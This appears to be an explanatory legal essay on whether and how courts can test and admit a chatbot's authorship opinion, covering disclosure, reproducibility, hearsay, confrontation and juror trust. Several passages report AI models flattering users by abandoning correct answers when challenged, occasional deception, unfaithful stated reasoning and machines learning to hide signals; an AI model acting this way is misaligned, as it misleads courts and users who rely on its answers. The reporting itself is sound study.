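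The rule of three accounts for bad luck in drawing the test cases, but not for a flaw that all the cases share. Suppose the chatbot matches two texts mainly because both complain about city contracts. If it were tested on 300 pairs of texts by unrelated people writing about their holidays and neighbours, it might make no false matches, and the calculated upper limit on its false-match rate would be 1%. To detect the problem, the examiner would need to test it on letters from other builders who had lost contracts with the city.

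## Getting the records and access needed to check an output

An examiner who wants to try the chatbot on letters from other losing bidders has to give it the same instructions the detective did. If the detective kept only a printout of the answer, nobody can do that, or rerun the comparison with his remark left out, even if the court is willing to consider the result.

### What the opponent should receive

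Robert Thies, a lawyer who supported Rule 707, listed what the party offering an AI output should typically be able to identify, early enough for the other side to review it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included the list in its papers for May 2026. His ten items would apply to the letters as follows:

| Record | In the letters case |
|---|---|
| System, developer and version | Which chatbot, and which release of it, gave the answer |
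| Purpose and known limits | Whether the developer warns against using it to identify people |
| Data supplied | Both letters, all 400 emails and everything else in the prompt |
| Output offered | The full answer |
| Settings | The level of randomness, and whether the chatbot could search the web |
| People and steps | Who ran it, when, and what they chose to include |
| Test results | Error rates on short letters, if anyone has measured them |
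| Intermediate results and changes | Earlier drafts, follow-up questions and any editing |
| Maintenance and updates | Whether the developer changed the model around that date |
| Record-keeping | What the company logs and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the answer |

The list does not clearly cover runs that the detective made and then ignored, which may be what the defence needs most. Suppose the model names the builder in only 30% of runs, and the detective tries five times:

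chance that at least one run names the builder = 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

He could then print the one answer he liked. US prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, which should include the runs that named someone else. But if he deleted those conversations, prosecutors may have no record of them to disclose.

The ordinary disclosure rules are less clear. In written testimony for a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Robert Friedman of the law firm King & Spalding said that the civil rules require detailed disclosure about expert witnesses but do not clearly require it for an output offered without one. A party might merely list the printout as an exhibit and give notice that it is authentic. Capra, the committee's Reporter, thinks the civil and criminal rules on reports and tests already cover such outputs. Even if he is right,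 the builder might get the printout without the prompt or the other runs.

### Records that reveal tampering

Another commenter, Joseph Zaki, suggested that judges consider whether the proponent has tamper-evident records, which would reveal a missing or altered input. In his view, the records should also identify the model version and the conditions under which it ran, and let outsiders verify that nothing is missing. Without such records, Zaki argued, it may not be feasible to assess whether the model's conclusion is valid.

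The most common way to make records tamper-evident is a hash chain, according to Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

fingerprint of record n = hash(record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

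If the detective deleted the third of five runs, the later fingerprints would no longer match. But whoever controls the log could delete the run and recalculate the later fingerprints. The police could guard against this by giving a copy of each new fingerprint to someone independent. Even then, the log would not include a run that the detective made on his own phone.

Vela and Pellicer built a system for investigating attacks on computer networks that fingerprints its model and prevents anyone from retraining it during a case. These measures show that the model used in the case is the one the laboratory certified, but not that the laboratory was right to certify it. In their own system, a training bug went unnoticed until they tested the model on a recording of real network traffic and it classified all the legitimate traffic as malicious.

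### Why a hosted model may be impossible to rerun

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and the user sees only what the developer's website or app returns. Even with the exact prompt, an examiner may get a different answer. One reason is the random choice of each piece of text, which a setting called temperature, T, controls:

probability of a piece = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all possible pieces)

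Suppose the only two candidates are the builder's name, with a score of 2, and another name, with a score of 1. The model names the builder 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always names him. Ordinary chat apps usually do not show this setting.

Turning randomness off may not be enough to reproduce an output, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in that order, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A hosted service processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order. A tiny difference in a total can decide a close choice between two words, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking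 Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times with randomness off and got 80 different answers. When they changed the software so that the order no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The chatbot may also tailor its answers to a user's earlier conversations, so the defence could get a different result from a new account. The developer may also have withdrawn the version the detective used. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this helps the builder only if his expert can run the preserved model.

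An examiner does not need an identical answer each time, though. The New York City Bar Association asked the committee whether courts would consider language models inherently unreliable because they answer the same prompt differently. The judge in *Weber* thought Copilot's varying figures counted against it. For the letters, it matters more whether the model names the builder at a steady rate. If it does so in 90 of 100 runs one week and 89 the next, both sides can test what changes that rate. Dorothy Haraminac, a forensic practitioner, proposed requiring stability instead of reproducibility.

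Nobody can measure a rate from a single printout once the model is no longer available. Kamaria's *Suggestion Regarding Proposed Rule 707* (2026) offers the committee a four-tier framework for identifying what the available record can establish. A single printout can establish only what the model wrote on one occasion, which is much less than the prosecutor wants to prove.

The detective could have avoided most of these problems by using a dated version of the model through the developer's programming interface, saving every request and reply, and making 100 runs on the same day. An open-weight model would have been safer, because the police could have kept the parameters and the software themselves. Since he did neither, the builder's lawyer should immediately ask the court for an order preserving the model and its logs, and leave arguments about access for later, because the parties cannot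 recover a model that the developer has deleted.

### The fight over TrueAllele's source code

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the New Jersey Appellate Division, shows that a dispute over access can be about the terms of access. Prosecutors had charged Pickett with a murder in Jersey City, and the DNA program TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. Before cross-examining the program's co-founder, Mark Perlin, at a *Frye* hearing, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code, the outside software it relied on and its development records.

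Perlin said the code was a trade secret, that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and that competitors could profit from seeing how his worked. He also said the defence already had more than thirty validation studies and publications. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, which he estimated would take one person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection under supervision and video surveillance. The defence expert could take only handwritten notes, and would owe an automatic $1 million for breaking the agreement. The expert objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in other fields. The defence instead proposed a protective order, a court order limiting who may see the material and what they may do with it. The expert could use software to inspect the code and copy relevant lines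 into his report, but nobody with an interest in a competing product could see the code. Perlin's estimate of the reading time is a good argument for the defence's terms, because an expert can search and test code much faster with a computer than by reading it and taking notes by hand.

The trial judge refused the request, but the appeals court ordered disclosure, including bug reports and records of changes, under a protective order. It held that a defendant must show a particularised need, and that judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and any other relevant facts. The court did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable. In *Wakefield*, by contrast, validation studies were enough without the code.

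The New Jersey judges had reason to think that validation studies might miss problems in the software. A defence expert who examined FST, a DNA program used in New York City, found that its code did not carry out the methods used in its validation studies. The judges also wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix in 2015 after a court forced its developers to reveal the code. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) responded with a list of what it called incorrect comments about its software in the case. According to Upturn, a group that studies the use of technology, the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

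### Face recognition in *Arteaga* and *Miles*

Police suspected Francisco Arteaga of a 2019 armed robbery after face recognition software matched his mugshot to grainy security footage. He requested thirteen items, including the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, the original and edited photographs, the full list of possible matches, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. A trial judge denied the request. Mawla (2023), writing for the appeals court in *State v. Arteaga*, reversed that decision and ordered disclosure of all thirteen items. The ruling did not decide whether the match was right. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) was pessimistic about what Arteaga had gained.

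In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed the ruling. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the thirteen items were not a checklist for every case. The prosecution had to identify the face recognition tools and materials it had used and disclose how it had used them. Miles could not yet obtain the source code or other proprietary information, because the record contained too little to show that he needed it.

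The prosecution argued that the search was irrelevant because it would not use the result at trial. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, also stressed that the technology played only a minimal role. But the court thought that information about the search might help Miles challenge the investigation or point to another suspect. By the same reasoning, even if the police used the comparison of the letters only to choose a suspect, the builder could still need to know what else the chatbot had said.

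*Miles* shows why a defendant needs the records of every search. A police report described "a positive match", but the prosecution later produced two searches, each with ten possible matches. In one, images of Miles were the top five results. In the other, he ranked eighth. The State Police had no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was very unclear where the results had come from.

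Disclosing basic information first is sensible, since a defendant cannot say what is wrong with a tool if he doesn't know which tool was used. But the later stage could be circular, because the builder might need the developer's secret information to find the flaw that would prove he needed that information. An expert could help by rerunning the tool without the detective's remark, if that changed the answer.

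### A secret score and a secret search

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a sentencing hearing, where the ordinary rules of evidence mostly do not apply. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges related to a drive-by shooting, and a report to the judge included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the developer kept secret how the program weighted its factors. He wanted a new sentencing hearing without the scores.

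Wisconsin's Supreme Court refused. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records behind the scores, and that the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway. It did not order disclosure of the method, but required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that the scores came from data about groups. Checking the inputs would have revealed an error in his criminal record, but not a badly chosen weight in the scoring method. Similarly, the builder could confirm that all 400 emails were his without learning how well the model compares authors.

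Courts have been stricter about Cybercheck, which its maker, Global Intelligence, says can use publicly available data to work out where a suspect was. NBC News reported in 2024 that an Ohio judge had excluded a Cybercheck analysis in 2023 after its creator, Adam Mosher, refused to disclose its methodology. A New York judge had excluded another because prosecutors had not shown that the program was reliable or well accepted. An expert told WIRED that the program's claimed accuracy was "highly suspicious" without more validation and openness about its methods and data. A company employee replied that analysts were manually replicating its findings. If so, the defence should receive those replications, including any that failed.

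Under the Ohio ruling, the party that chose the tool bears the consequences of secrecy. That is fairer than the result in *Loomis*, where the defendant had no say in the choice and had to accept the score.

### Whether protective orders are enough

The *Pickett* court said that trade-secret law protects secrets from business competitors and was never meant to hide relevant information from a defendant. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a computer science professor, also favour protective orders. They accept that trade-secret claims are legitimate but argue that a party cannot use AI evidence while objecting to all discovery about it.

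This works well when the secret is source code that one expert can inspect on one computer. New Jersey's Attorney General reasonably objected that an order offering no real protection would be inadequate in a competitive market, but conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution. A leading chatbot's parameters are harder to protect because a thief who copied them could run the model. An examiner would need expensive hardware to run it. The developer may also not be a party to the case. Mark Abramowitz of the law firm DiCello Levitt pointed out to the committee that many other programs pass their users' requests to ChatGPT, and asked whether OpenAI would then face full discovery.

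### What source code leaves out

In conventional software, the source code contains the rules that produce the result. If a breath-alcohol program averages two readings wrongly, a programmer can find the faulty line. The code that runs a language model mostly specifies general operations, such as multiplying lists of numbers. The same code can run a model that compares authors well or one that does it badly, depending on the model's parameters, also called weights.

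The software around the model is still worth inspecting. It might add hidden instructions to the detective's prompt, or drop some of the 400 emails to fit the model's length limit. The defence should ask for the exact text that reached the model, which could reveal either problem without a full review of the code.

An expert with access to the weights could replace internal values, trace the effect of the detective's remark and keep an unchanging copy for later tests. The training data could show whether it included the texts used in a validation study, or came mostly from writers unlike the builder. William Carlucci of the law firm Barnes & Thornburg told the committee that disclosing a full set of training materials would be impractical because of its size and confidentiality. It might be enough instead for the developer to search the data for the builder's name and for passages from the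 test letters, and report what it found.

For most purposes, though, the builder's expert needs only query access, the ability to send prompts to the version the detective used and record the answers. The expert can then rerun the prompt with the remark removed or the misspelling corrected, and measure error rates, without the developer handing over the model's weights. But an ordinary account may not allow enough queries. Testing 600 pairs of texts with five wordings and ten runs of each takes 30,000 queries. The developer would also have to keep those queries from the prosecution, because they would reveal which weaknesses the defence was looking for.

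## Cross-examining an AI output

With enough queries, the builder's expert can find out before trial what changes the chatbot's answer. At trial, a lawyer usually attacks an accusation by cross-examining the person who made it. The detective can testify, but he did not compare the letters with the emails himself, and the law is unsettled on who should answer questions about a program's comparison.

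### What cross-examination is meant to expose

Suppose a neighbour testifies that she saw the builder post one of the letters. She may not have seen him clearly because the street was dark, or she may have forgotten which evening it was. Her wording may mislead if by "the builder" she meant any man in work clothes. Or she may be lying because he owes her money. Cross-examination lets the defence ask about all of this in front of the jury, while she is under oath and facing the man she accuses.

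Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), argues that machines can mislead a jury in similar ways, and calls their faults "black box dangers".

| Fault in a human witness | Roth's counterpart in a machine | In the letters case |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Falsehood by design, whether a person planned it or the machine learned it | Training may have rewarded answers that please the user, so the model agrees with the detective |
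| Unclear wording | Inarticulateness | "He wrote both" could stand for a probability of 60% or 99% |
| Faulty perception | Analytical error | The model treats a complaint about a city contract as a sign of authorship |
| Faulty memory | None | The model's claim that few people write "definately" may be false |

Her examples of falsehood by design include Volkswagen's diesel cars, which engineers had programmed to report misleading emissions during tests. Another example is a group of robots searching for food that learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it, although nobody had programmed them to do so. To illustrate unclear wording, she imagines an eyewitness who is "damn sure" of an identification and means about 80% sure, while the jurors assume 99%. Jurors could misread "almost certainly" in a chatbot's output in the same way.

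Roth sees no machine equivalent of memory loss, which is right for a breath-alcohol tester but less clear for a language model. When a model writes that a misspelling is rare, it usually has not looked up the figure. The claim comes from what its parameters retain from training, and it can be wrong in much the same way as a person's recollection.

### Whether an AI process can be cross-examined

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules stated in May 2026 that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". That is true of a face recognition program, which only returns a list of photographs, but anyone can question a chatbot and get a fluent reply. In 2017, Roth suggested that courts might one day require depositions of systems that can answer questions. A lawyer could use them to clear up ambiguities, pose hypothetical cases and press the system on inconsistencies. She thought an oath and a physical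 appearance would add nothing, unless someone programmed a robot to show physical signs such as sweating.

The committee's statement is therefore too broad, but it holds for much of what makes cross-examination work. A human witness can be prosecuted for lying, and a foolish answer can be used against her for the rest of the trial. A chatbot faces no penalty for a false answer, and what it says in one conversation does not bind it in the next. Hypothetical cases are the exception, because a lawyer can give the chatbot different letters and see what it actually concludes, whereas asking a linguist what she would have concluded from them yields only her prediction.

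The committee's draft note to Rule 707 mentions other ways to attack an output. The opponent might offer data or a rival expert, or show that the system has produced contradictory outputs. The note compares this last method to Rule 806, which lets a party attack the credibility of an absent person whose hearsay the jury has heard. In the letters case, the defence could offer the runs in which the chatbot named somebody else. Roth points out that the existing rules on impeachment, meaning attacks on a witness's credibility, are written for human witnesses and would need some changes.

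### Hearsay and Bellin's proposal to extend it

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Federal Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so most courts hold that a machine's output cannot be hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the government used a Google Earth map to prove that officers had arrested a man on the American side of the Mexican border. The program had marked the spot with a digital tack. The appeals court said that a tack placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay", but that this one was not because the program had placed it. internetcases describes a more recent insurance dispute, *Malia v. State Farm*, in which the court rejected a hearsay objection to a wind report that combined storm models, radar data and AI. But in 2008 a Delaware court excluded driving estimates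 from the website MapQuest as hearsay.

Roth rejects some defendants' argument that the programmer is the real speaker, because a programmer who designs a machine to report events has not witnessed those events. An engineer at the company that made the chatbot has never seen the threatening letters and has no opinion about who wrote them.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and using the existing exceptions to decide which of them a jury may hear. His abstract, printed in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), starts from the gap that troubled the rule-makers. No rule squarely stops a police officer from repeating ChatGPT's conclusion that the defendant was guilty, although the hearsay rule would stop the officer from repeating another person's.

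Under his proposal, the judge would exclude the detective's account of the chatbot's answer unless an exception applied. The business records exception should not apply, because the detective produced the answer to help a prosecution. The prosecutor could try the residual exception in Rule 807, but it requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, so the prosecutor would presumably need good test results. A linguist who had used the model could still testify under Rule 702. The proposal would not affect statements offered for a purpose other than proving that they are true. In an example from Pace University, a chatbot tells someone the deadline for an injury claim. If the claimant repeats this only to explain why he filed late, it is not hearsay under either definition.

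The proposal would solve the detective problem, but the hearsay exceptions are a poor guide to whether a program is accurate. Courts admit an excited utterance on the theory that a shocked person has no time to invent a lie, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot. The business records exception could also let in too much. An insurer that used the same AI to estimate damage on every claim could argue that each estimate was a routine record. Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn, whose work Vanderbilt University's *How to cross-examine a machine in court* (2019) covers, complain that business records already escape some scrutiny because the opponent has no equivalent of cross-examination to test the process behind them.

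Roth raised wider objections nine years before Bellin's article. She thought the hearsay rule would be hard to adapt to machines because it is built around the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination. She also thought a broad ban suited machines less well than people, because human failings were a main reason for using machines. Bellin answers that his rule would not ban all AI statements. But a judge applying it would have to assess reliability through exceptions written for people, while under Rule 707 the judge would assess it directly.

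### The constitutional right to confront witnesses

In a criminal case, the Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court has applied this right to testimonial statements, usually meaning those made mainly for use in a prosecution. If the person who made such a statement does not testify, the prosecution generally cannot use it unless that person is unavailable and the defence has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

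Later decisions apply the right to confront witnesses to forensic analysts. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used signed certificates from analysts to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Court held that the analysts had to testify. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had certified a driver's blood-alcohol level was on unpaid leave, and a colleague who had not observed the test testified instead. The state argued that the machine was the true accuser and the analyst a "mere scrivener" who had copied down its number. The Court disagreed, because the analyst had also certified that he had followed the protocol, that the sample had arrived intact and that it belonged to this driver. The defence was entitled to question him about those claims, and perhaps about why he was on leave.

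In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the substitute expert gave his own opinion, based on the absent analyst's notes. Arizona's courts had reasoned that the notes only explained the basis of his opinion. The Supreme Court held that they came into evidence for their truth, since they could support his opinion only if they were true. It left the state courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, lower courts now disagree about whether an expert may rely on a testimonial report that the jury never hears about, though most appear to say no.

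These cases would help the builder with the human part of the comparison. If a police technician ran the chatbot and wrote a report on how he did it, the prosecutor probably could not have a linguist vouch for his work. The technician would have to appear and answer questions about the prompt. A certificate under Rule 902(13) might still authenticate a copy of the printout, because *Melendez-Diaz* distinguished authenticating an existing record from creating new evidence for a trial.

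None of the three decisions settles whether the chatbot's own answer is a witness's statement. Justice Sotomayor, concurring in *Bullcoming*, expressly left open how to treat raw data from a machine. Lower courts have mostly said that machines are not witnesses. *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024) describes a Pennsylvania assault case in which prosecutors relied on a report from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots by their sound. The appeals court said nobody could cross-examine the report's author because a computer had generated it. It also held that the report was not made mainly for a prosecution, and that holding alone would have been enough to reject the confrontation claim.

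### Whether the software or its developer is the witness

*People v. Wakefield*, the New York case in which validation studies made up for undisclosed source code, also dealt with confrontation. The defendant was accused of strangling a man. The state laboratory had calculated a probability of 1 in 1,088 that an unrelated person contributed to the DNA on the back of the victim's collar. TrueAllele analysed the same data and reported that the defendant was 170 quintillion times more likely to be a contributor than an unrelated person. The two statistics measure different things, but the second is far more impressive to a jury. The defence wanted to confront whatever had produced it, arguing that the source code was the real accuser and that Mark Perlin, the program's developer, was only a substitute.

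Writing for New York's highest court in *People v Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022) agreed that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, since prosecutors had ordered it for this case. But she held that the source code was not the declarant (the person who makes a statement) because code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined". She relied on the human part of the work, since an analyst had set the program's parameters after reviewing the data, and both the laboratory analyst and Perlin had testified. She also read *Bullcoming* as having implicitly rejected the idea that a machine can be a declarant, a reading that is hard to reconcile with Sotomayor's concurrence.

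The intermediate court had been more cautious. It declined to say that "an artificial intelligence-type system could never be a declarant", and it described the report as the joint product of people and technology (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2019). Judge Rivera, who concurred in the result in 2022, thought the program came close to replacing human analysts. She would have held that the trial judge was wrong to admit its results without outside review of the code, but she considered the other evidence overwhelming. She also wrote, according to New York Appellate Digest, that the court had not decided whether a defendant could get the code under a protective order in a future case.

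The prosecutor in the letters case would have difficulty relying on *Wakefield*. DiFiore could point to a developer who fully understood how his program worked and had answered the defence's questions. Nobody can fill that role for the chatbot, because its developers never wrote a method for comparing authors. If a right to confront the machine is rejected because a knowledgeable human is available instead, that reasoning does not apply to the chatbot.

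Roth argues from history that machines can bring back the practice the Sixth Amendment was meant to end. English magistrates questioned accusers in private, and the Crown later used their sworn statements in place of live testimony. A state that has software produce an accusation, and then shields the software from scrutiny, gains a similar advantage. Roth thinks the usual objection, that a machine cannot make a solemn declaration as a witness does, misses the point because the people who use the machine know what its output is for. Her argument is strongest for secret software built for prosecutions. The chatbot was built for general use, but the detective asked it for an accusation, and that may matter more than its intended use.

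Even if a machine counted as a witness, a court would have to decide what confronting it meant. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) gives the example of a machine that draws a suspect's portrait from witness interviews. A defence lawyer can cross-examine a sketch artist but cannot question the machine about its biases, and the article concludes that machines should not replace human witnesses. Welton assumes that a right to confront machines exists and adapts it to the technology. Source code might have revealed an error that the FBI found in 2015 in PopStats, a DNA program it had used since 1999. It would reveal much less about ShotSpotter, which learned its method from data, so Welton thinks error rates would probably have been more useful to the defendant in the ShotSpotter case. The equivalent for the builder would be the chance to run the chatbot himself.

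### Questioning an expert or a developer

In the absence of a right to confront the model, the builder's lawyer can question a person about it. An expert who did not build the system can explain how it was tested and how the detective used it. Daily Journal's *You can't cross-examine a machine* notes that a lawyer can ask a human expert why some data received priority and how confident the expert is in the conclusion. An expert who relied on the chatbot cannot answer the first of these for the model, but should be able to answer others:

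- How many times did anyone run the comparison, and what did the other runs conclude?
- Did the prompt identify the suspect, and what happens without that information?
- On how many pairs of short letters has anyone tested this version of the model?
- Would you have named the builder if you had never seen the model's answer?

Each answer commits the expert to a claim, and the defence can use the records to contradict a false one. But a well-qualified expert may lend authority to an AI output they cannot evaluate. Roth warns that experts often just repeat a machine's output, and that their testimony may then "create a veneer of scrutiny". If the linguist answers "no" to the last question, she is repeating the output in this way.

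A witness with the right job title is not enough. Accurso reports in *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction* that New York's highest court reversed a store robbery conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the testifying DNA analyst was sufficiently involved in the last crucial step of the test. Cheng argues that the court should examine the laboratory's procedures instead of the individual analyst, because a laboratory treats every sample in the same way. That is persuasive for a laboratory with a fixed routine, but the detective had no routine, so he has to be questioned about what he typed.

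A developer knows things that an outside expert may not, such as what text reached the model and whether the company's tests showed that the model tends to agree with users. In *Wakefield*, Perlin could explain why his program used data that the laboratory had ignored, but an engineer from a chatbot company could not explain in the same way why the model connected the letters to the builder. Many people work on each model, and Roth adds that programmers often cannot predict what their complex programs will do.

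### Questioning the model

Karnow (2018), in *The Opinion of Machines*, argued that courts should admit the opinions of neural networks, partly because people already trust such systems outside court. He also called for meaningful cross-examination about the risks of those opinions. Karnow, a retired California judge, returned to the subject after chatbots had made the risks more familiar. *Testing the Kelly test* (Karnow, 2026) lists invented facts, occasional deception, different answers to the same prompt, and sycophancy, the tendency to produce whatever pleases the user. Karnow also doubts that evidence about one version of a model applies to the next.

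Sycophancy is a serious problem for anyone who wants to question a model as if it were a witness. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten language models classification tasks and then challenged their answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions. The challenge turned a wrong answer into a right one in 43.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 14.7%. The researchers knew the correct answers when they argued for or against them, but the lawyers in the letters case do not know who wrote the letters, so the model might agree with whichever lawyer spoke last.

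A retraction in front of the jury would look dramatic, but it might mean very little. Suppose the model is right about authorship 80% of the time, and that a challenge makes it abandon 40% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones:

chance that the first answer was wrong, after a retraction = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 24%

The chance that the answer is wrong is 20% before the challenge and falls only to 17% if the model repeats its answer. Newer models may retract less often when challenged, but a model that never retracted would be no more informative, since it would repeat its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones. Before a retraction can count as evidence, someone has to measure how often this version of the model retracts right answers and how often it retracts wrong ones.

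Asking a chatbot for its reasons has a different weakness. The model writes a new account each time, and two accounts may disagree even when neither reflects what caused the answer. A change of story suggests that a human witness is lying or has forgotten, but in a chatbot it may only reflect randomness in how the model picks words. Experiments on stated reasoning also show that a consistent account can still leave out the main cause.

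### Asking why and running it again

The builder's lawyer can avoid these problems by changing the material instead of asking the chatbot about it. Suppose the expert asks the chatbot three hypothetical questions, 20 times each, in fresh conversations that contain the original prompt and answer. The expert then makes each change and runs the comparison 100 times. The model named the builder in 90 of 100 runs with the original material.

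| Change to the material | What the model predicts when asked | What happens in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "definately" in the letters | 17 of 20 replies: it would no longer name the builder | It names the builder 88 times |
| Leave out the detective's remark | 16 of 20 replies: it would still name the builder | It names the builder 35 times |
| Keep the remark, but substitute another losing bidder's emails and name | 19 of 20 replies: it would not name the other bidder | It names the other bidder 81 times |

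All three predictions are wrong, though they are fairly consistent and a jury might find them convincing. The defence also learns something from the reruns that it might never have learned by asking. The third change works like a police line-up, in which a witness sees the suspect among people known to be innocent. If the chatbot accuses whoever the detective says he suspects, its accusation of the builder is nearly worthless, even if its remarks about spelling are good.

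Any one substitute bidder might write like the author of the letters, or even be the author, so the expert should repeat the substitution with several bidders, using emails of similar length and subject. At most a few of these bidders can have written the letters. The test could also help the prosecutor. If the chatbot named the builder 90 times and each of five other bidders fewer than five times, the defence could no longer argue that the remark alone produced the answer. The prosecutor would still need an error rate from letters with known authors.

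The expert should do this work before trial. A single demonstration in the courtroom is risky because the model names the builder in about one run out of three even without the detective's remark. If that happens, the jury will see the model name the lawyer's client again.

### Models that question each other

Lawyers could also have one model cross-examine another. In a 2023 study by Roi Cohen and colleagues, one language model made a factual claim, and a second asked it follow-up questions, looked for contradictions among the replies and decided whether the claim was false. In several settings, this caught more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it flagged were false. The method depends on false claims leading to contradictions, so it may catch a model that invents a date and is then asked about the events around it, but it can miss a mistaken opinion about who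 wrote a letter, which need not contradict anything else the model says.

In debate experiments, two debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Julian Michael and colleagues tested this in 2023 with human debaters, using questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, which could support their arguments with quotations the judge knew were genuine.

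| Judge | Accuracy without a debate | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging for an adversarial system. But the debates helped partly because they gave judges passages from a story the judges could not otherwise see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, and debate between two AI advisers improved their accuracy by about 10% over a single adviser.

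The letters case falls between these experiments. Jurors can read the letters and emails for themselves, so quotations would add little. But they don't know how common the shared habits are, and a debater's claim about that would need checking like any other. Two copies of one model may also miss the same things. If the model tends not to mention the detective's remark, neither copy may raise it. A second model would be more useful to the defence before trial, when it could suggest causes for the builder's expert to test by rerunning the comparison.

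### Human experts under the same questions

People also give inaccurate accounts of their own judgements. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and none mentioned the pair's position.

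Experts have this problem too. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case about five years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints were the pair the FBI had notoriously matched by mistake. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original conclusion. This was the human equivalent of changing the detective's remark and running the comparison again. It revealed an influence that the examiners might sincerely have denied in court.

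Cross-examination is good at catching witnesses who lie or have not done the work, but much less good at catching those who are sincerely mistaken. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth (2023) includes eyewitnesses among those whose errors cross-examination may fail to expose. In *Machine Testimony*, she observes that it does not seem to have helped in wrongful convictions based on junk science.

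Still, the builder can challenge a linguist more easily than the printout, because the defence can hold the linguist to her reasons and look up her earlier cases. But the chatbot has an advantage over her because it can judge the letters again without remembering its first answer. In *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to Cheng and Nunn, Roth argues that many of the tools they propose for testing processes, such as wider disclosure, would be equally useful for human testimony. A court could ask the linguist to compare the letters with emails from six unnamed bidders before anyone told her which one the police suspected.

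## How jurors and judges weigh AI outputs and explanations

If the judge admits the chatbot's answer, the jurors have to decide how much it counts against the builder. No published experiment seems to have tested how mock jurors weigh a language model's opinion on who wrote something. The closest experiments concern sentencing advice, medical scans and factual questions. Most participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear the witnesses and then deliberate.

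### More trust and better-placed trust

An explanation can make people believe a system more without helping them notice its mistakes. Suppose people judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with and without an explanation:

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 | 85 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 60 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 130 | 125 |

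A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. People now accept 145 answers instead of 110, but they make slightly more mistakes. Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate the ability to tell right from wrong from a general readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. In this example d′ is 0.78 both with and without the explanation, so the explanation only made people more willing to say yes.

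The same explanation can look useful if the system is usually right. If 90% of the system's answers are correct, the explanation raises the share of correct decisions from 69% to 80.5%, but people would reach 90% if they accepted every answer. A lawyer should therefore ask how often people accepted the system's wrong answers.

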